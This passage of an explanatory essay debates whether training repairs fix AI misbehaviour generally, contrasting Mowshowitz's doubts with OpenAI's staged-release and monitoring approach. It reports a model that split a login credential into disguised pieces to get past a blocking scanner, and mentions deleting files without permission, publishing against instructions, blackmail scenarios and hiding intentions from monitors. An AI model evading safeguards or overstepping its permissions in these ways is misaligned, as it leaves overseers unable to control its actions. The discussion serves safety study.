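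Mowshowitz doubts that training the model to remember instructions addresses the cause. In one incident, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It said, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner, which is hard to explain as forgetting. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's new monitor catches such attempts without making the model less inclined to try. A more capable model might find ways round the monitor, and he worries that further training could teach it to hide its intentions.

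OpenAI agrees that tests built from incidents aren't enough, and says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore combines testing with a limited release, close monitoring, and the ability to pause the model or return to an earlier version. It uses each new failure to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access. It also used training to make repairs, so it did not rely on monitoring alone.

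The disagreement is largely about whether such repairs change the model's general tendencies or only its behaviour in situations like the ones that prompted them. Developers can test this by leaving whole kinds of failure out of training, as well as variants of one kind. For example, if OpenAI trained a model on incidents where it evaded a scanner, it could test whether the model still deleted files without permission or published results against instructions. Improvement on all three would count against Mowshowitz's view, while improvement on scanner evasion alone would support it. Anthropic's experience with blackmail scenarios suggests either result is possible. Training on close copies of the test helped little, but training that explained the reasons for good behaviour carried over much better.

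Good results wouldn't rule out a failure that nobody has thought to test, so OpenAI's case for staged release holds whichever side is right. Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as one layer of protection, but not as a substitute for a trustworthy model. His objection applies less to the kettle refund, because the shop's agent confuses two numbers rather than searching for ways around the refund limit.

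A staged release would not help the shop much with this failure. The shop gets 200 complaints a year, so a new version serving 10% of customers would handle fewer than two a month, and the failure could return without anyone noticing for weeks. Comparing every refund with the order's price would catch an overpayment the first time it happened. But returning to the old version wouldn't recover the money, so the shop still needs the hard limit.
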